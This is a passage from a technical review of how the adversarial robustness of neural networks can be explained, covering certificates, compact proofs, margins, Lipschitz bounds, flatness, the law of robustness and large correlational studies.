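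The prediction must also hold on disturbed inputs, and explanations found on clean inputs often do not carry over. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this on language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers often read a model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the overlap (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.27 in the worst layer, and 0.05 when a second model rephrased the whole sentence. Some of the change is genuine, because GPT-2's next-word prediction also changed for 21% of the single-synonym edits. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims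 to prove that a finding about a model holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, but its multi-layer proofs have so far covered only four layers of a synthetic model.

Finally, the explanation must account for most of the effect. Suppose researchers removed some property from Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. If the network's accuracy under attack fell from 45.8% to 43%, the property would be a real but minor cause of robustness. If accuracy fell to 5%, the property would account for most of the robustness, though not necessarily alone. In the invented network, either lowering the threshold to 0.3 or subtracting 0.6 from the score destroys all the robustness at the chosen input.

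A complete list of a network's weights would come close to passing all four tests. It is not a measurement, and a computer can use it to work out the result of any change to the network or of any attack. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, identifies this problem in early versions of the interventionist account, which allow that a short, high-level explanation can be good but give no reason to prefer it to one in full physical detail.

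On the unifying account, which Schuster and Boge attribute to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, we understand more when a few patterns of argument cover many different cases. For robustness, that favours a property that accounts for many images and networks over a separate explanation for each. But Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off in which the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description that nobody can grasp, and every simplification loses some accuracy. How much loss is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a network needs more detail than someone deciding whether to trust one prediction.

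### Whether a proof already explains

One might argue that a certificate is already an explanation:

1. To explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions.
2. A certificate deduces that the label cannot change from the rules of arithmetic, the network's weights and the input.
3. The weights and the input determine how the network responds to every change, so they are the right conditions to start from.
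4. Therefore, a certificate explains why the network is robust at that input.

Premise 1 is the classical account of scientific explanation, which has a well-known problem. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Premise 3 is meant to meet this objection, since a certificate deduces behaviour from weights, which is the right direction for an explanation. It also matters little that the deduction is mathematical rather than causal. *General Interventionist Theory*, a thesis chapter, sets out to extend Woodward's account to mathematical explanations.

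The more serious difficulty is that a deduction can be correct and still give no insight. To prove that one of Shi and colleagues' digit classifiers withstands any single flip on a given image, we could flip each of the 256 pixels in turn and check that the label never changes. This proof is valid and meets every premise, but it consists of 256 measurements. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, count checking every possible input as an interpretation that provides "zero understanding" of how a network works inside. A verifier that splits a problem into thousands of cases may produce little more than a long calculation, with no shorter reason for the result. That calculation also would not help with the next image.

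So premise 1 is too weak, though some proofs contain a reason. For the earlier score $1.5-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, the proof by linear bounds works because the two $\max$ terms can never both be large. A proof by cases reaches the same result, but a reader could easily miss that reason in it.

### Looking for reasons inside certificates

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method for finding the important parts of a certificate. They define a proof feature as the range that the verifier computes for one unit in the last hidden layer. After this layer the network only takes weighted sums, so it is easy to see what each unit contributes. To remove a proof feature, they set the unit's outgoing weights to zero. A set of features is sufficient if the verifier can still prove robustness with all the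 others removed.

Each feature gets a priority, which is an upper limit on how much removing it could change the verifier's result. The priority is the largest absolute value in the unit's range, multiplied by the absolute value of the unit's weight in the correct label's lead over a wrong one. A unit with a range of 0 to 3 and a weight of 2 has a priority of 6, while one with a range of 0 to 0.5 and a weight of 5 has a priority of 2.5.

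The ProFIt algorithm keeps the top half of the ranking and runs the verifier. If the proof still works, it discards the bottom half and continues with the top half. If the proof fails, it keeps the whole top half permanently and searches the bottom half for any others needed for the proof. Because the number of candidates halves each time, 1,000 units take about ten runs.

Banerjee and colleagues tried this on the first 500 test images of two standard datasets. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 at a very small $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2/255. "Certified" training uses a verifier's bounds instead of attacks.

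| Training | Images proved robust | Units in the layer | Average units kept, random ranking | Average units kept, ProFIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 277 | 100 | 30.36 | 11.12 |
| Adversarial | 298 | 100 | 31.22 | 9.74 |
| Adversarial and certified | 267 | 250 | 30.10 | 9.03 |
| Certified | 265 | 256 | 7.96 | 5.30 |

They then mapped how strongly each pixel affects the top-ranked feature. In ordinary networks, the feature depended on both the object and the background. Adversarially trained networks filtered out some of the background. Certified training removed most of the background and some parts of the object, while the combined method kept the object and filtered selectively. Different verifiers led to the same top feature in more than 95% of cases.

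Banerjee and colleagues found a robustness indicator, a property that appears in robust networks and is missing in others, whether or not it causes the robustness. Their results do not show that the robust networks are robust because they look at the object. The verifier also proved the ordinary digit network robust on 459 of 500 images, at a budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on average about two of its 100 units were enough for the proof. A proof can evidently succeed while relying partly on the background, at least when the budget is small. At the larger budgets, Banerjee and colleagues left out the ordinary networks because they were not robust. They also did not change a network's reliance on the background and measure its robustness again.

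ProFIt takes each unit's range as given and does not explain why the range is narrow. The width of the range depends on all the layers below, which are the hard part of the network to understand. ProFIt also needs a verifier, so it cannot yet handle networks as large as ImageNet classifiers.

### Shorter proofs as a measure of understanding

Short proofs may show understanding, even though long ones can be uninformative. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, but someone who knows how it works should be able to prove nearly the same figure with far less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores an explanation by the length of the proof it allows and by how close the proven accuracy comes to the true one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this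 method for testing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whatever technique produced the explanation.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences. A transformer has a step called attention, which sets how much each item in a sequence contributes to the output. In these networks, attention to a number grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and the network then copied whatever it attended to. Given 12, 60, 5 and 61, a network puts about 3.4 times as much attention on 61 as on 60, and almost none on the others.

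They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. The table shows four.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also use the fact that attention grows with size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the network's matrices with much simpler ones | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |

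The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. If one of these networks is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences made from them, so the verifier can skip most of the 16.8 million sequences. Truer explanations also gave better bounds on accuracy. Some proofs treat attention as a single simple pattern, and among proofs of the same kind, networks closer to that pattern tended to get a higher proven accuracy.

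These proofs concern accuracy over all inputs rather than resistance to an attack, but the same score could apply to a certificate. The main obstacle would also apply, because an explanation never fits a network perfectly and a proof must cover the worst case for the leftover errors. If ten errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 3 in size, but a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for 10. The problem grows when errors pass through several matrices. In one case, Gross and colleagues' worst-case limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof showed nothing.

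Yip and colleagues later extended the method to a small transformer with an ordinary hidden layer of the kind described earlier, which the transformers of Gross and colleagues lacked. Their network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that each hidden unit acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the areas of the rectangles add up to approximately the right integral. This description let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running the network on every pair of inputs.

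Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. All 100 were almost perfectly accurate. They used their explanation of how the networks work to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. For roughly half the networks, the explanation gave no guarantee of accuracy. They inspected those networks and found that many had a different internal structure from the one the explanation describes. A correct explanation of one network could therefore be wrong about another, even though the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

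The same experiments show that intervening on a network can be a weak check on an explanation. A series of interventions had failed to refute an earlier explanation of these networks. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and they again failed to refute it. When turned into a compact proof, the explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't treat a useless bound as strong evidence against one, because the problem may be in how the explanation was turned into a proof.

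Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each type of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them using a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gives meaningful bounds within single layers, but the errors for the whole model are still too large to prove anything useful.

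### When there may be no short explanation

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short description of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. Robustness could also lack a short description. An attacker's perturbation passes through the layers too, and a network might withstand it only because thousands of small effects happen not to reinforce one another.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, considers this a basic limit of proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that an absence of structure is hard to prove. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer. ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that the parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relation.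 For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, this method estimated the accuracy much more closely than the proofs did. But the assumption suits average accuracy better than robustness, because an attacker searches for inputs on which the small effects add up.

ARC also offers a way to decide whether a better explanation is likely to exist. It adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once we have it. Its example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all come up heads, so the total is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state and lowers the total to about 107. A fuller explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is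 the exact negation of the top half. This takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise, because either a statement or its negation is always true.

If no explanation has a lower total than a plain list of cases, ARC accepts the list as good enough. It also suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. When the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

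Failed attempts to find a short explanation of a particular network's robustness are weak evidence that none exists. The earlier explanation that Wu and colleagues tested proved nothing about any of the 100 networks, and a better one then worked for almost half of them. A counting argument shows that most functions have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible functions. However, training does not pick functions at random, and a network can be robust for a simple reason even if the rest of what it does is too complicated to describe briefly. For example, a network might first round every pixel to black or white and then look up the result in a huge table. If all the pixels are already close to black or white, small changes cannot affect the label, whatever is in the table.

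Better evidence would be a network that resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones, because that would suggest a separate solution for each image. But Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network resists attacks on 45.8% of test images, which it never saw in training, so something in its weights works beyond the images it learned from, though it could still be too long for a person to follow.

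Even then, the question of comparison might have a short answer. Suppose a million weights computed the first term of the invented network's score, identically in the robust and fragile versions. There might be no short explanation of why that term stays positive under attack, but the threshold would still explain why only one version is robust.

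## Margin, smoothness and flatness as explanations

A single threshold explained the robustness of the invented network with two inputs. For networks with millions of weights, researchers have looked instead for numbers that summarise the whole function, such as how far the correct label's score is above the next highest, how quickly the scores change as the image changes, and how much the loss rises when the weights change. Some of these numbers can guarantee robustness, and some correlate with it across many networks. There is much less evidence that any of them explains why one particular network is robust.

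### A lead in the scores and a limit on slope

An image's output margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Its input margin is its distance to the decision boundary, measured in whichever norm the test uses. An output margin of 2 doesn't determine the input margin, because the output margin could shrink quickly or slowly as the image changes.

A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly it can shrink. If $g(x)$ is the lead at image $x$, then $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for $g$ when

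$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of images. A local Lipschitz constant has to satisfy this only within a stated distance of one image, so it can be much smaller. Researchers call a network smooth when its constant is small.

Suppose the lead at an image is $m$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes the label. Some other label now scores at least as high as the correct one, so the lead has fallen by at least $m$. But the Lipschitz condition allows it to fall by at most $L\|\delta\|$. Therefore $m\le L\|\delta\|$, or

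$$\|\delta\|\ge \frac{m}{L}.$$

With a margin of $m=2$ and a Lipschitz constant of $L=4$, no change to the image smaller than 0.5 can change the predicted class. A local Lipschitz constant is enough if it holds everywhere within 0.5 of the image.

The true distance can be much larger than $m/L$. The earlier one-input network with the score $4-x-3\max(0,x-1)$ has a lead of 4 at $x=0$ and a Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope) of 4, so $m/L$ guarantees a distance of at least 1, although the boundary is at 1.75. This underestimate is safe, unlike the earlier overestimate from the slope at $x=0$.

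The input margin of a deep network is hard to compute, so the training method in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) works on a lower bound. It increases the margin in a layer's representation while limiting the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Whether a large margin explains robustness

Saying that a network is robust because its margin is large only restates the measurement if "margin" means the input margin. If it means the output margin, the explanation is separate from the measurement but fails the test of intervention, because rescaling the scores changes every output margin without moving the boundary.

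The ratio $m/L$ does better, because rescaling the scores multiplies $m$ and $L$ by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. Someone can also compute a value for $L$ from the weights, without running an attack, and use it to predict the results of untried attacks. If two networks both have a lead of 2 at some image, and their Lipschitz constants are 4 and 20, the guaranteed distances are 0.5 and 0.1. When these are close to the true distances, the first network is more robust at that image because its lead shrinks more slowly.

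That explains the robustness, but only shallowly, because it doesn't identify what in the weights keeps the slope low. It also covers only the robustness that the bound guarantees. The one-input network withstands a change of 1.5 at $x=0$, but its ratio of 1 accounts for only two thirds of that distance. In deep networks, a Lipschitz constant derived layer by layer is often so large that the guarantee is close to zero even where strong attacks fail.

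Within one network, the output margin can still show which images are fragile. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network margin-consistent if ranking images by output margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin, their distance to the decision boundary. Suppose two images have output margins of 2 and 1. If the output margin shrinks at a rate of 4 around both, their input margins are 0.5 and 0.25, and the order is the same. If it shrinks at a rate of 10 around the first image, that image's input margin drops to 0.2 and the order reverses. The paper uses the output margin to find vulnerable images in adversarially trained networks. Some of these networks are not margin-consistent, and for those it trains a small additional model to predict a better substitute from the network's features.

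### Gradients and curvature

The input-gradient norm is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It measures how steep the loss is at the image itself, so it takes much less computation than a Lipschitz constant. Trainers can also change it deliberately. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained ImageNet networks with a penalty on this norm, using only unaltered photographs. The networks came close to the state of the art in robustness, although their training included no attacks.

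This is some of the best evidence that a small gradient helps to cause robustness, but the penalty worked well only in networks with smooth activation functions. This is likely because units with a sudden bend, such as $\max(0,x)$, let a network have a gentle slope at the photograph and a steep one just beyond it, as the one-input network does. The penalty also made the gradients look more like the photographs, so the norm was not the only thing that changed.

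The slope at an image can also mislead when the decision boundary is curved. Boundary curvature is the rate at which the boundary bends away from a flat surface. Take a network with two inputs and the lead

$$g(x_1,x_2)=1-x_1-k\,x_2^2 .$$

At the point $(0,0)$, the output margin is 1 and the gradient has length 1 for every value of $k$. If $k=0$, the boundary is a straight line at a distance of 1. If $k=4$, the boundary bends towards the point, and its nearest part is at about $(0.13, 0.47)$, only 0.48 away. Curvature alone therefore makes the network with $k=4$ about half as robust at this point.

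*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends, to test one form of the idea that less curvature is always better. Robustness was highest when the function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and lower on both sides of that range. A normalised measure of the loss's curvature was lowest in the same range. Reducing the activation function's curvature therefore did not always reduce the loss's curvature, and robustness tracked the curvature of the trained network's loss rather than that of its activation function.

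### The universal law of robustness

Other researchers have asked how smooth a network could possibly be, given its size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit. If a function with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy labels on inputs with $d$ dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. Simply fitting $n$ labels takes roughly $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays small takes roughly $nd$.

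The law has three assumptions. First, the parameters have bounded size, and the function varies smoothly with them. Second, the labels are partly random, and the function fits them so closely that it must have memorised some of that randomness. Third, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

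In outline, the proof runs as follows, for inputs with a length of about 1 and labels that are randomly +1 or −1:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. By isoperimetry, it cannot be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. At least one of these sets has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. The function therefore fits all $n$ random labels with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
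3. With $p$ bounded parameters, there are only about $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions to choose from, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.
4. The probability that any of them fits is then at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Ignoring the other factors, a network with 60,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{784}=28$. If its output is 1 at some image, changing the image by only 1/28 might bring the output to zero. With 47 million parameters, this lower bound falls to 1, which allows a function whose output reaches zero only if the image changes by at least 1.

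Bubeck and Sellke compared this with the digit networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Digit images vary in far fewer independent ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, for which the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. The same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. They call the comparison highly speculative. The law concerns $L_2$ distance and the fit to training data, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new images under $L_\infty$ attacks.

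Later work has tested how much the law depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and obtains a limit of order $n^{1/d}$, which is only about 1.01 for the digits. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, shows that the original rate still holds under a weaker assumption that allows more extreme inputs, provided the network does not have too many parameters per training example. Networks with $nd$ parameters usually have too many. For them Peter proves a weaker law and gives an input distribution for which no stronger law holds.

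Even if the law applies in full to image classifiers, it cannot explain why one of them is robust. It sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, but a network with enough parameters can still have a far larger one. Shi and colleagues' two classifiers for digits had the same $n$, $d$ and $p$ but differed greatly in robustness, as did Mądry and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The law could explain why a network that is too small is *not* robust. Peter also cites work on random features, a simple type of model that stays fragile however many parameters it has.

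### Flatness in weight space

Flatness concerns the weights instead of the image. A network's loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise it, and sharp if they raise it a lot. A single multiplication shows the connection with robustness. If a weight of 2 acts on an input of 3, the result is 6. Raising the input by 10% gives 6.6, and so does raising the weight by 10%. So if the change to the weight barely raises the loss, the change to the input barely raises it either. This equivalence is no longer exact in a deep network, because an altered image passes through many nonlinear layers.

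Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, made the case for flatness in adversarial training. They changed the weights at random, attacked the images again with the new weights, and recorded how much the loss rose. They made each layer's change a fixed fraction of that layer's size. This matters because multiplying one layer by 10 and the next by 1/10 often leaves the function the same, but would alter a flatness measure that used changes of a fixed absolute size.

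Across many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, flatter networks had a lower loss on attacked test images. One variant, which also perturbs the weights during training, cut the error under AutoAttack from 62.8% to 54.3%. Using smaller batches instead cut it to 58.2%. The loss around the resulting weights looked no flatter when Stutz and colleagues plotted it, so something other than flatness evidently made the network more robust.

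Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what one common measure consists of. For the last layer of weights $w$, acting on a representation $\phi$ and producing probabilities $\hat y_j$, the sharpness at one image is

$$\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j).$$

The sum depends only on the network's confidence. With two labels, it is 0.5 when each has probability 0.5, and about 0.02 when one has probability 0.99. Confidence alone can therefore make the loss 25 times flatter, even if the answer is wrong. Walter and colleagues found that attacks often moved images out of sharp regions and into large flat ones, where the network was confident but wrong.

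The formula also makes flatness easy to fake. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 shrinks the wrong labels' probabilities, as does the rescaling that masks gradients. These probabilities shrink far faster than $\|w\|^2$ grows, so the measured sharpness falls almost to zero even though every image keeps its predicted label.

Walter and colleagues argued that flatness guarantees robustness within a small distance of an image, and derived a certificate from it. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found an error in that certificate. The derivation assumes that after training the loss has no slope at each image, so that only curvature matters. But training at best brings the *average* slope to zero. In Opazo's counterexample, the training data contain the input 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability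 of 2/3. The slopes for the two labels cancel on average, but neither is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the certificate allows.

Opazo found the same problem when perturbing the last representation of five ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. For 24% of network-image pairs, the loss rose by more than the chosen tolerance within the radius calculated as safe from curvature alone. Opazo's corrected bound also includes the slope.

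Opazo also showed that the measured sharpness can change while the network's function does not. Adding the same vector to the weights of every label shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the measured sharpness can grow without limit. Penalising it during training therefore does not act only on a property of the function. When two versions of a network computed identical probabilities, a training step with the penalty turned them into different functions. A corrected measure, which first removes the part of the weights that all labels share, avoided this.

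### A comparison of 1,344 networks

Most of these studies tested their favoured property on a limited range of networks. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, carried out a much larger test. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying eight choices:

- the architecture (three sizes of residual network)
- the training method (ordinary, or one of three kinds of adversarial training)
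- the number of attack steps during training (1 or 10)
- the optimizer (a standard one, or one that also perturbs the weights)
- the batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- whether to crop and flip the images
- whether to add extra data
- whether to stop training early

They attacked every network with ten steps of PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on their six processors. On 30 networks from RobustBench the two attacks gave closely related results, with two exceptions.

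The study mainly examined the robust generalization gap rather than robustness itself. This gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but no network withstood it on more than 65% of test images, so the gap reached at least 35 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. A pair of networks agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and $\tau$ is the share of all pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. If five of six pairs agree, $\tau$ is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. The table gives $\tau$ over all the networks for a selection of measures, all computed on the training images. The last column uses robust accuracy on test images in place of the gap.

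| Measure | A higher value means | $\tau$ with the gap | $\tau$ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output margin in probability, attacked images | larger lead | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Output margin in probability, unaltered images | larger lead | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Loss on attacked images | worse fit | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | less smooth | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Input-gradient norm, unaltered images | steeper loss | −0.42 | −0.17 |
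| Rise in loss, random weight changes | sharper | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Rise in loss, worst-case weight changes | sharper | −0.07 | 0.18 |

Kim and colleagues' results show that networks with larger margins on attacked images have larger gaps, with a correlation of +0.79. However, the list of key findings in their introduction describes this correlation as "significant negative". The correlation of −0.78 in their results is between the gap and the loss, which falls as the margin grows. Their discussion also fits the positive sign, since they conclude that raising the margin beyond a certain point harms generalization. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, repeat both the word "negative" and the conclusion it contradicts.

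The high correlation is also less informative than it looks. The margin on an attacked training image is positive exactly when the attack has failed, so the average margin on these images is close to a measure of robust accuracy on the training set. That accuracy is one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap, which may explain much of the correlation.

A small gap also doesn't mean that a network is robust. A network that fails on every attacked training and test image has a gap of zero. One that withstands the attack on 90% of training images and 55% of test images has a gap of 35 points but is far more robust. A larger margin on attacked images can therefore accompany both a larger gap and higher robust accuracy on test images. There may still be an optimal loss on attacked training images, since test robustness was highest among networks whose loss was between 0.5 and 1.0, and some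 networks with a lower loss did worse.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a reason why smoothness can widen the gap. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits the training labels with a mean squared error of $r$. An attack of size $\rho$ moves its output by at most $L\rho$, so its attacked training error is at most $(\sqrt r+L\rho)^2$. On new data, nothing can predict the noise, and the error is at least $\sigma^2$. The gap in error is therefore at least

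$$\sigma^2-(\sqrt r+L\rho)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $r=0.01$, the minimum gap is 0.09 if $L\rho=0.3$ and 0.21 if $L\rho=0.1$. The smoother function has the larger guaranteed gap because it still fits the memorised noise under attack.

The table also partly reconciles the findings of Kim and colleagues with those of Stutz and colleagues. Kim and colleagues conclude that flatness is a poor guide to the gap. Worst-case flatness was nearly unrelated to it, and networks that were flatter under random weight changes tended to have larger gaps. But those networks also tended to have higher robust accuracy on test images, which is close to what Stutz and colleagues had measured.

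Kim and colleagues regard the input-gradient norm as the most consistent measure. When they held any one of the eight choices fixed and let the others vary, its average correlation with the gap stayed between −0.31 and −0.45. It also had the strongest correlation, −0.35, among networks with a similar loss on attacked images. Among those networks, the correlation for the margin on attacked images fell to 0.13, as one would expect if that margin mostly reflects how well the network fits the attacked training set.

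Here a steeper loss goes with a smaller gap, the opposite of what one might expect from the experiments that penalised the gradient. The two findings are compatible because those experiments measured robustness rather than the gap. The gradient norm is the most consistent indicator of the gap but a very poor predictor of robustness itself. A steeper loss was only weakly associated with lower robust accuracy on test images ($\tau$ = −0.17). Kim and colleagues also tried to predict each outcome with a linear formula based on the gradient norm and the loss on attacked images. It accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap but only 9% of the variation in test robust accuracy.

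No measure was reliable in every setting. When Kim and colleagues changed one training choice at a time, the standard deviation of the gradient norm's correlation exceeded its average for all eight choices. This spread is partly because a choice with two options can only give a $\tau$ of 1 or −1. But it also means that the measure often ranked two otherwise identical training set-ups in the wrong order.

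They also examined more than 100 networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The input-gradient norm and several margin measures still correlated with the gap on all three datasets, with an absolute correlation of at least 0.25. These networks included transformers and others unlike the original 1,344, so the pattern extends beyond one family of architectures.

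Xu and Zhang have since proposed an index that combines weight size and curvature. For each layer, they multiply the squared size of the weights by the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights, take the square root, and add up the results. If a layer's weights are scaled by 10 and the next layer compensates, the first factor becomes 100 times larger and the second 100 times smaller, so the product stays the same. They report that the index follows the gap closely during adversarial training, and that adjusting the learning rate in response to it improves robustness. This makes the index useful for guiding training, but the improvement could also come from other things that a different learning rate changes.

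### How pooling networks can reverse a trend

A correlation across many networks can even have the opposite sign to the correlation within each kind of network. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Here are six invented networks of two architectures:

| Architecture | Size of weights | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 30 |
| Small | 60 | 35 |
| Small | 70 | 40 |
| Large | 150 | 10 |
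| Large | 160 | 15 |
| Large | 170 | 20 |

Within each architecture, networks with larger weights always have larger gaps, so $\tau$ is 1. The six networks form 15 pairs. The six pairs that share an architecture follow this trend, but in all nine pairs that mix architectures, the network with larger weights has the smaller gap, so the pooled $\tau$ is $(6-9)/15=-0.2$. Someone who relied on the pooled figure might enlarge a small network's weights to reduce its gap, although the trend among small networks suggests that this would increase it.

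Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this. One measure of weight size ranged from about 50 to 100 in their smallest architecture and from 140 to 200 in a larger one. Its correlation with the gap was 0.18 across all the networks but averaged 0.37 within a single architecture. Combining different networks can also create a correlation. One flatness measure had a correlation of 0.59, mainly because it separated robust networks from fragile ones. Among networks that fitted the attacked training images reasonably well, the correlation fell to 0.26.

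Holding one training choice fixed only partly solves the problem, because the other seven still vary and any of them could produce the same effect. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) had already argued, for ordinary accuracy, that researchers should look at the settings where a measure performs worst as well as at its average performance. None of the 24 measures it examined was reliable in every setting.

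*Position* (2025) adds a test that applies to a single training set-up. Small changes to the optimizer or the stopping rule usually leave a network's accuracy on new data almost the same, so a measure that captures the cause of that accuracy should also stay almost the same, but many measures change a great deal. By contrast, Shi and colleagues' digit classifiers differed in robustness even though only their random seeds were different, so a measure that explained this difference would have to change with the seed.

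## Robust and non-robust features

Margins and slopes describe how fast a network's scores change, but not which patterns in an image the network responds to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that much of the fragility comes from patterns in photographs that help to predict the label, even on new images, but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. People can't see these patterns, but networks come to depend on them because ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label.

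### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network uses it. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho .$$

This means that $f$ tends to have the same sign as the label. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation from the allowed set $\Delta$ for every image:

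$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and the two labels are equally common. The first number, $x_1$, equals $y$ for 90% of inputs and $-y$ for the rest. The second, $x_2$, always equals $0.1y$. The attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2.

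The feature $f_1=x_1$ has a usefulness of $0.9-0.1=0.8$. The attacker can lower this by 0.2, but $f_1$ is still useful at 0.6. The feature $f_2=10x_2$, scaled by 10 to have a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 1. But the attacker can move $x_2$ from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, which changes the usefulness to −1.

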